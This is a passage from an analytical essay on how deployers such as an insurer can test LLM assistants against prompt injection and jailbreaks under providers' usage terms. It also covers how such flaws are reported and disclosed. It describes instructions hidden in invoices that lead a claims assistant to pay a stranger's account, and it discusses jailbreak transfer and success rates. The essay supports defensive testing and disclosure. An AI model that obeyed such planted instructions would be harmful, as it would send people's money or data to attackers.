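Critics can argue that the bans restrain the attackers who matter less. Cross reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35. The two tests can't use identical attacks, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Even so, the model seems to have been very good at resisting users, whom OpenAI could ban, and noticeably worse at resisting strangers who hide instructions in documents.

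This argument is strong for an insurer whose assistant can make payments. Planted instructions cost almost nothing to send, and a successful one may leave no trace in the chat. A ban on prompt injection in the provider's terms doesn't make these attacks less likely, but it may stop the insurer from finding out whether they work.

Providers can reply that direct jailbreaks cause most of the misuse of the model itself. Someone who wants help with hacking usually needs a long conversation with the model, which a sentence hidden in an insurer's invoice is unlikely to provide. Jailbreaks also become more dangerous as models become more capable. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A customer who jailbroke such a model could use it against many companies, while a planted document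 normally gives an attacker only the access that one kind of assistant already has.

The state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic reported in November 2025 were users of Claude, which fits the providers' view that direct jailbreaks cause most misuse. A handful of cases doesn't establish this, but it's very likely true of attempts to get dangerous knowledge or skills, because the attacker has to receive the answers. But a customer who checks whether an invoice can trigger a payment isn't looking for such answers.

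The developers evidently think outsiders should test models with planted text. The first Gray Swan competition offered $40,000 in prizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the partners. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty for indirect injections against the software that real agents run on. But the organizers choose the targets, so these contests don't cover an insurer's own product.

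The best argument for including planted documents in a ban is that criminals need somewhere to practice. The fraudster can't send hundreds of trial invoices to the insurer without attracting attention, but could open an account with the same provider, build an imitation of the claims assistant and refine the attack there. A ban gives the provider grounds to close that account, though the fraudster could practice on an open-weight model instead. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But they also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen and failed against every closed model, so an attack refined on one model may not work on another.

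This argument justifies closing a fraudster's practice account, but not the account of an insurer that can show the assistant is its own.

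## How much a deployer can test without breaching the terms

Defenders can argue that the bans place little burden on deployers, because a deployer such as an insurer can learn most of what it needs without attacking the provider's model. It can test its own software with the model removed, practice attacks on a model that anyone may download, and read the provider's published results. The argument is strong where ordinary software can prevent the harm, but much weaker where the insurer depends on the model's judgment.

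### Taking the model out

A stub is a small program that stands in for a larger one during a test. The insurer's engineers can disconnect Claude from a copy of the claims assistant and connect a stub that sends only improper requests. The stub sends the payment tool requests to pay a stranger's account, exceed the limit, pay the same claim twice, or pay hundreds of small claims in an hour. It also sends the search tool requests for other customers' records. The engineers check that the surrounding software rejects every request.

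None of the providers' terms prevents this, because nothing hostile reaches a provider's model. The test also needs little repetition, because a payment limit normally produces the same result every time, whereas an attack on a model may fail 99 times and then succeed.

Assuming the worst about the model is a sound way to design limits. Anthropic does this for equipment whose actions are high-risk, requiring the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits on things like speed and force "independent of model output". After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues also called for defenses in the system around the model, such as keeping untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next.

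But a stub can't reveal harm that the insurer's own rules allow. Suppose the limits are $200 per claim and $5,000 per day. If a hidden instruction gets the assistant to approve and pay a policyholder's false claim for $150, every check passes. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions like this, closely related to the agent's task. The stub test shows that a hijacked assistant can lose at most $5,000 a day, but not how close to that limit the real losses would come. It also can't show whether the assistant will insult people.

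### Planting a harmless instruction

A canary test runs on the real model but uses a harmless instruction, such as a request for an invented word hidden in an invoice. Antivirus testers have long done something similar with the EICAR file, which does no damage but which antivirus programs treat as a virus. Microsoft mentions EICAR files as a way for customers to test their own monitoring.

A canary test shows whether text in an invoice can change what the live assistant does while the provider's filters are running. It is less useful for predicting theft. A model might add an odd word to a summary but refuse to pay an unknown account. It might also leave out the word but make the payment, because a payment can look like a normal step in handling a claim, while an invented word looks out of place. A real attack could therefore succeed more often or less often than the canary test.

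It is unclear whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms allow the test, because it still sends a prompt injection to the live model. SpaceXSI forbids it, and Cohere and Mistral probably do too. AWS is the most permissive, provided the document doesn't defeat a safety filter.

### Practicing on another model

The insurer can also connect the copy of its assistant to an open-weight model running on its own computers. Its testers can then attack as often as they like, subject to that model's license. If the insurer rents the model from a host such as Groq, the host's usage policy also applies. This is a good way to test whether the document reader passes hidden text to the model, or whether the insurer's alarms detect a suspicious payment.

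It is less clear whether the results apply to Claude. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on 15 models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the stronger model, carried over much better, succeeding 44–81% of the time on the others.

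Testing on a stand-in can therefore give the insurer both false alarms and missed attacks. Many attacks that work on the stand-in will fail on Claude, so the team may spend weeks fixing problems its customers would never encounter. The stand-in would also have resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5, depending on the model chosen. Some of that gap is chance, since attacks often failed when repeated on the same model they had originally broken. But testers who practice on a weak model may never discover sophisticated attacks, because simple ones already work.

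Jailbreaks seem to transfer between models better than planted instructions do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*JailBound*, 2026) developed jailbreaks on a fairly small Qwen model and tried them on others. On average, the jailbreaks worked 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41–61% on six open-weight models. The researchers used two search methods, and the one that generally worked better in direct attacks produced jailbreaks that transferred worse to every other model. So the insurer can't assume that the attacks that work best on the stand-in are the most likely to work on the system it deploys.

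*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that a much higher share, 76.7%, of attacks developed on one open-weight model drew harmful content from OpenAI and Google models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, found that most attacks suited a particular model and task, but a significant number worked on several models with small changes.

Across these studies, the share of attacks that carried over to commercial models ranged from 0% to 77%, and those models were older than the ones companies deploy now. An insurer could narrow that range for its own assistant only by sending the attacks to the live model, which the terms restrict.

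A stand-in model is more reliable for checking whether the testers' attacks work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, which here means trying the attacks on a model the team already knows is vulnerable. If the attacks rarely break even that model, their failure against Claude is only weak evidence that Claude is secure.

### Tools and results that others publish

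Free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT save a deployer a lot of work. So does the test environment from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which they released so that anyone can try new attacks in it. But a license to use these tools doesn't give a deployer permission to use them on Claude.

The insurer can use published test results without risking its account, but they describe somebody else's product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test environments. It adds that these rates don't measure the chance of a breach in a real product.

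The Decoder reports that attackers of Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark when given up to 15 attempts. An insurer would be wrong to conclude from the 2.0% that Opus 5 is about twice as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over single attacks, and the attacks were different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this kind of mistake to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The insurer can more safely compare results from the same benchmark over time. On Gray Swan's, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

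Even a published success rate of zero doesn't prove that attacks will always fail. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and none of the scenarios involved this insurer's claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

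### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose the insurer gets permission to attack the live assistant and wants to know how many attempts it needs. If an attack has a true success rate of *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1% and 300 attempts, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 attempts fail, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. More generally, if all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

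The insurer has five types of attack to test, so it needs 1,500 hostile requests. Pooling the results across types doesn't reduce that number. If all 1,500 requests fail, the average success rate is probably below 0.2%, but one type could still succeed 1% of the time if the others never do. Testing for lower success rates takes far more attempts, as Kaur's sample sizes show.

| Rate to rule out | Failed attempts needed per attack type | Total for five types | Successes expected from 10,000 hostile documents at that rate |
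|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 149,780 | 1 |

An attack that works 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of going unnoticed in a 300-attempt test. If criminals sent 10,000 documents containing it, about ten would succeed. At $200 each, the insurer would lose $2,000, which it can easily absorb. But if each success sent a policyholder's medical records to a stranger, ten successes would be a serious breach. A stub test and a sensible limit may therefore be enough for small payments, while an assistant that handles health data needs much more testing.

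A persistent attacker also has good odds at a 1% success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that 90 independent attempts at that rate have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

A provider that looks for patterns of abuse may well notice 1,500 hostile requests. An insurer that repeated the test for every weekly release would send 78,000 a year. Spreading them over several accounts would make matters worse, because Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection. It would be much better to use a single test account and tell the provider about it.

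### Why the real limit is weaker

The 1% limit holds only if the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. Testers usually write a few templates and vary the wording, so if one version fails, the others probably will too. Suppose the 300 attempts come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300 attempts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. Kaur describes this as an approximation, but this kind of correlation certainly raises the limit. If all 25 versions of a template always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 12 attempts, with an upper limit of 22%.

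Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because a fixed list of prompts doesn't imitate them. Kaur argues that an expert's campaign of a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, counts as one trial. If that campaign fails, the insurer can be 95% confident only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time. Ten failed campaigns by different people, each starting afresh, would lower that limit to 26%.

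A skilled campaign can still be very informative. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur imagines a procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 attempts, all unsuccessful, to provide as much evidence, if one attempt in 1,000 broke an unsafe system and one in 2,000 broke a safe one. The insurer could therefore learn more from a few expert testers than from thousands of automated prompts, and would send the provider much less hostile traffic. But the experts would be making a sustained effort to defeat the model's safeguards, which is what the bans most clearly target.

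Successes can also cluster, because a criminal who finds a document that works will send it again. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. So 10,000 copies of one good document could succeed thousands of times, rather than the ten times expected from an average success rate of 0.1%. The $5,000 daily limit would then matter far more than the average success rate.

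### What to put in a request for permission

The insurer could avoid asking Anthropic for permission by building on one of Microsoft's own AI services, whose rules already encourage such tests. But testing that assistant wouldn't show how the one that runs on Claude behaves. To stay with Claude, the insurer needs Anthropic's written permission or a contract clause that allows the tests.

A provider deciding whether to allow thousands of hostile messages would probably want somewhat more than the short description OpenRouter requires. The insurer's request might include the following.

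| Item | What the insurer could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | We will test our claims assistant and its later releases, using invented customers and our own money. We won't seek help with weapons or other serious crimes. |
| Accounts | All tests will come from one named account, separate from the one that serves customers. Our staff and one named testing firm will use it. |
| Dates | We will test for six months, with up to 1,500 requests per release and an agreed maximum per minute. |
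| Methods | We will use jailbreaks that seek abusive language, direct prompt injection and instructions planted in documents. Tests may be manual or automated, and testers may adapt their attacks to the replies. |
| Handling of outputs | We will use harmful outputs only for internal evaluation and reporting, restrict who can see them, and delete them after an agreed period. We will privately report any technique likely to work on other products. |
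| Contact | A named person will be available during every test and can stop it within minutes. |

The methods are broad and the scope includes later releases, so that the team doesn't have to apply again for every new attack or update.

Anthropic also forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization. If the insurer wants to train a filter on the replies its attacks produced, it should request authorization for that at the same time.

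If no attack succeeds in a test, the insurer should record how many independent attempts it made, how many templates they were based on and the exact version it tested. Otherwise its managers may read the result as much stronger than it is.

### What only the live assistant can reveal

Some of the assistant's defenses exist only on the provider's servers. The insurer can copy its system prompt and tools to a stand-in, but it can't copy Claude's training, the probes that inspect documents for planted instructions, or the Anthropic safeguards that sometimes pass a request to an older model. How often a doctored invoice gets through depends on how all of these defenses work together with the insurer's own instructions. The provider can change its defenses at any time, so last month's result may no longer hold.

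Fixes may also work differently on the stand-in and on Claude. Suppose the team adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in documents, and attacks on the stand-in then succeed less often. On Claude, the same line might make no difference, or it might make the assistant ignore a genuine letter in which a customer asks for payment to a new account. The team can check how the assistant handles the genuine letter with an ordinary test that no provider forbids. But to find out whether the line stops attacks, the team has to attack the live assistant before and after the change.

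The claim that the bans do little harm is therefore mostly right about payment limits and access to records, which the insurer can test without the model, but wrong about insults, small false claims and misleading summaries, where the model's own behavior is the main defense. If the insurer can't get permission to test those, it can only look for successful attacks after release, in its payment records and customer complaints.

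## Reporting flaws: what carries over from software security

An insurer that attacks its own claims assistant may find a weakness that puts other companies at risk too. The software industry has long handled such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on when to publish. AI companies have adopted parts of this system, but it does not fully suit jailbreaks and prompt injections. An insurer that reports one may also have to admit that it broke the provider's terms.

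### How software companies handle reports

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the vendor, which may ignore the report. The finder can also publish the details, which pressures the vendor but helps attackers. Researchers and vendors argued about this for years, and coordinated disclosure was the compromise.

The finder privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. It then releases the fix with a public advisory, usually crediting the finder, so that customers know to install it. A deadline keeps the vendor from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a fix.

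Some flaws affect many vendors at once. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases since 1988. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain, it takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and then publishes advisories, so no vendor can suppress a finding. Its default deadline for disclosure is 45 days.

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process, though neither sets a fixed deadline. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and fixes flaws internally.

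Many companies also pay for reports through bug bounties, which give people who find a flaw a reason to report it to the vendor instead of selling it to criminals. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft paid out more than $17 million in one year and Google $11.8 million. Each program has a scope, which lists the flaws it covers, and a report outside that scope usually earns nothing.

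AI companies have been slower to set up such channels. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found no way to report a flaw at 36% of them. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their disclosure policies. Among the policies that addressed such flaws, 71% accepted prompt injections but only 27% accepted jailbreaks.

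### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

Programmers can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 had no such fix. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, a side effect that customers rarely face with a software patch. Blocking one technique doesn't remove the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks full resistance is probably impossible for any model.

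Google has argued that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports them, since the company had the new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order restricting the model. A 90-day deadline would have been reasonable for blocking that technique, but not for fixing the general weakness.

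Most software flaws can be triggered reliably once someone knows how, whereas an attack on a model may work only some of the time. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March accepts attacks planted in third-party text only if they succeed at least 50% of the time. This rule filters out flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks, because a fraudster who can send a hundred invoices will still profit from an attack that works 10% of the time.

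It's also hard to show that an attack meets the threshold. If it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 36% to 81%. Checking a fix is just as hard. If the same attack fails 20 times in a row after the fix, the tester can be 95% confident only that it works less than 14% of the time.

Many attacks also work on more than one company's model, as Dziemian and colleagues' reruns showed. When a software flaw affects many vendors, it is usually because they share code, so they can often work out who is affected. But AI developers train their models separately, so a finder may have to try the attack on each model to learn whom to warn, and each attempt may break another company's terms.

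Another difficulty is that some jailbreaks, such as one that makes a chatbot insult people, don't breach anyone's security. Piao and colleagues describe a debate over whether this matters. Some people judge a flaw by its outcome, so a command that leaks data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Others think AI flaws need their own rules because they exploit behavior a model has learned from data. Judging by outcomes works well for the insurer's payment test, in which money goes to the wrong account, but it's unclear how to classify the insults this way.

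Companies also lack an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Anthropic is drafting a counterpart with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from 0 to 4. Anthropic would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get a 0 overall.

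Such a scale might have helped in June 2026. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, so it would have been useful for the government to check it against a shared scale. However, the scale would be of little use for the insurer's invoice, because a successful attack there gives the fraudster money but no new hacking ability.

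### Which reports the four largest programs accept

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly judge flaws by their outcomes. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft pay for some prompt injections that harm another user, and all four exclude most jailbreaks from their standing bounties.

Google's AI bug bounty program probably excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that trigger an action or leak data. That would explain why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes some that qualify, such as one that makes Google Home unlock a door. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *FLARE-AI*, a study of 12 reporting systems, which found that Google accepts three of Google's four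 categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere.

Microsoft rates an injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft handles harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. Its Copilot Bounty Program pays up to $30,000, but it normally excludes flaws in applications that users have built and injections that affect only the attacker. It refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

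OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak result that its safety bounty doesn't cover. The insurer's insult test could therefore break OpenAI's usage policy without producing any result that the bounty covers.

The bug bounty policy that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to reproduce them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it's unclear whether this applies to emails about jailbreaks.

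| Company and date of rules | Planted instructions | Jailbreaks | Other route for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not mentioned | Out of scope | Email; separate programs for cyberattacks and weapons |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | In scope if they reliably hijack a victim's agent and cause harm | Out of scope | Private campaigns on particular harms |
| Google, October 2025 | In scope if they trigger harmful actions or leak data | Out of scope | Feedback tools inside each product |
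| Microsoft, April 2026 | In scope if they harm another user's security | Harmful content is out of scope | Microsoft's research portal |

Some of the other routes have restrictions. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks related to weapons has offered up to $25,000. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons-related bounties must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

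Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, as opposed to a particular bad answer, and no guarantee of a reply.

### A standard report and a coordination center

Thirty-four researchers proposed a more complete system in their March 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes that paper's main recommendations.

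Finders would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. For a harmful output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce it. Reporting the rate suits unreliable attacks better than a 50% threshold does, because the recipient can weigh a low success rate against the possible damage.

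Developers would run reporting programs that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They would accept anonymous reports and exempt finders from liability if they followed the rules.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including model developers, hosting services and companies that build applications. It would decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time. Majumdar and colleagues suggest letting organizations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". An insurer could presumably subscribe to reports about the model its assistant uses.

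The main progress since then is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. They had found that reporting forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and that most asked for a model's name but not its version or how the finder accessed it, which developers also need to know. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each.

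FLARE-AI has six required fields and adds other questions where relevant. It asks at the start whether a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs those cases to the appropriate authorities. The finder can download any other report or have the tool send it to several organizations. The tool can produce a report without storing it on a server, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

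The tool is still at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that, at launch, reports reached only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Future work, according to its developers, includes better support for flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, such as from a model to the products built on it. The insurer's flaw could be one of these.

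Developers already share some flaws with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks in confidence. The group planned to extend this sharing to outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, so an insurer would probably have to wait a long time to be included.

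### Who should fix the insurer's flaw?

Suppose the insurer's red team hides an instruction in a repair invoice, and the assistant pays $150 to an account that doesn't belong to the policyholder. The payment went through because the model followed the hidden instruction and the insurer's payment tool didn't check who owned the account.

The insurer should fix the payment tool immediately. Checking the account holder's name would stop this theft even if Claude kept following the hidden sentence. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own because it controlled the affected product, but in this case no single company controls everything that failed.

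| Party | What it can change | When the insurer should tell it |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's engineers | Payment checks, limits and human review | Immediately |
| The supplier of the document reader, if the insurer bought one | Whether the reader passes on text that people can't see | Once the team knows that the reader did so |
| Anthropic | The model's training and the probes that inspect documents | Once the team can repeat the attack |
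| AWS, if the insurer uses Bedrock | AWS's own filters, but not Claude's training | At the same time as Anthropic |
| Other companies that use Claude | Their own payment checks | Through Anthropic or a coordinator |

Anthropic already knows that planted instructions sometimes work, so it may learn little from one more example. The insurer can test how general the attack is by running the same invoice through an application that only summarizes documents. If Claude obeys the hidden sentence there too, the technique may well work in other companies' products. The insurer's own prompt or tools are the more likely cause if Claude obeys it only inside the claims assistant. Without permission, however, this extra test could be another breach of the usage ban.

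None of the four companies' bounties clearly covers the finding. OpenAI's covers agents that OpenAI makes, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes flaws in applications that users have built. In early 2026, a temporary Microsoft bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excluded user-created agents with an insecure design, which fairly describes an assistant that pays without checking the account. These exclusions are reasonable, since Microsoft shouldn't have to pay for its customers' mistakes. They become a problem when a customer's mistake exposes a weakness in the model, because the provider may not read enough of the report to notice the weakness.

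Anthropic may pay a $100 bounty for a vulnerability that another company fixes with Anthropic's help. To report a weakness in how Claude responds, though, the insurer would probably have to use the model safety email address or its own contact at Anthropic.

### Does a report reveal a breach?

Unless an insurer has written permission to test, reporting a prompt injection that its own staff wrote would give the provider dated evidence that it did something the usage terms ban. With permission, it can report the finding without worry.

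The insurer could try to report anonymously. In the FLARE-AI survey, only three of the 12 systems allowed this, including Anthropic's bounty program and CERT/CC. But a useful report includes the exact input and the time of the attack, and Anthropic could search any logs it keeps for these details to try to identify the insurer. Leaving them out would make the flaw harder to reproduce.

Anthropic's promise not to sue may not help either. It covers research that follows the bounty policy, which excludes jailbreaks, and it doesn't mention account suspensions. The policy also requires researchers to use a HackerOne email address for any account they create and to mark their requests with their HackerOne name. A company that has already tested through its ordinary business account can't meet those requirements retroactively.

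It would be risky for the insurer to offer the details in exchange for a promise not to suspend it, because Anthropic protects only reports that are "unconditional". OpenAI likewise requires people to report security incidents unconditionally. These rules are meant to deter extortion, but they also make it awkward for a customer worried about suspension to negotiate. The insurer should therefore get permission before it tests, when it has no violation to disclose.

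If it's too late for that, the insurer could ask CERT/CC to pass on the report. An intermediary can withhold the finder's name, but it can't stop the provider from searching its own logs. This problem doesn't arise if the insurer discovered the attack because a fraudster tried it, since nobody at the company broke a rule.

The easiest choice for an insurer in this position is to fix its payment tool and tell nobody. It would lose nothing, but other companies that use Claude would remain exposed. Nobody knows how often this happens, since companies that do it have no reason to announce it. A provider could remove much of the temptation by promising not to suspend customers because of what they report.

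### Should customers hear about a flaw before the fix?

Secrecy matters more for a jailbreak than for many software flaws, because anyone who can copy and paste can use a published prompt. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Publishing a flaw also has less benefit when the provider runs the model on its own servers. Software vendors publish advisories partly because customers have to install the patch themselves, whereas Anthropic can update its safeguards for everyone at once. If a jailbreak makes a model explain how to build a chemical weapon, an insurer that uses the model can't do anything useful with an early warning, and telling thousands of customers would make a leak more likely.

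The argument is much weaker for the doctored invoice. Other companies can protect themselves immediately by tightening their payment checks, even if Anthropic needs months to improve the model. Those companies also bear the losses in the meantime. A warning could omit the attack itself but report that text hidden in invoices has caused an assistant to make payments, and advise companies to verify the account holder before they pay.

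Such a warning might give a few fraudsters the idea of planting instructions. But the technique has been public knowledge since 2023, so the extra risk seems small compared with the benefit to a company whose assistant pays without checking.

Providers also have reasons to wait longer than safety requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks, complain that developers dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. A deadline set by an outside coordinator would put some pressure on a company that responds this way.

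Confidentiality rules can also stop customers from warning each other. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written confirmation, although they may report similar flaws in other organizations' services. An insurer that used the program could report a similar flaw in its document reader to the reader's supplier, but without that confirmation it couldn't tell a rival insurer that Claude had followed a hidden instruction.

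The sensible rule is to warn people early if they can do something about the flaw. The insurer would tell Anthropic and AWS first. Within a few days, those two companies would send a warning, without the attack text, to customers whose assistants can make payments or send out private data. They would have to take part because an outside coordinator doesn't know which companies have built products on Claude. The full details could wait until Anthropic had a fix or an agreed deadline passed.
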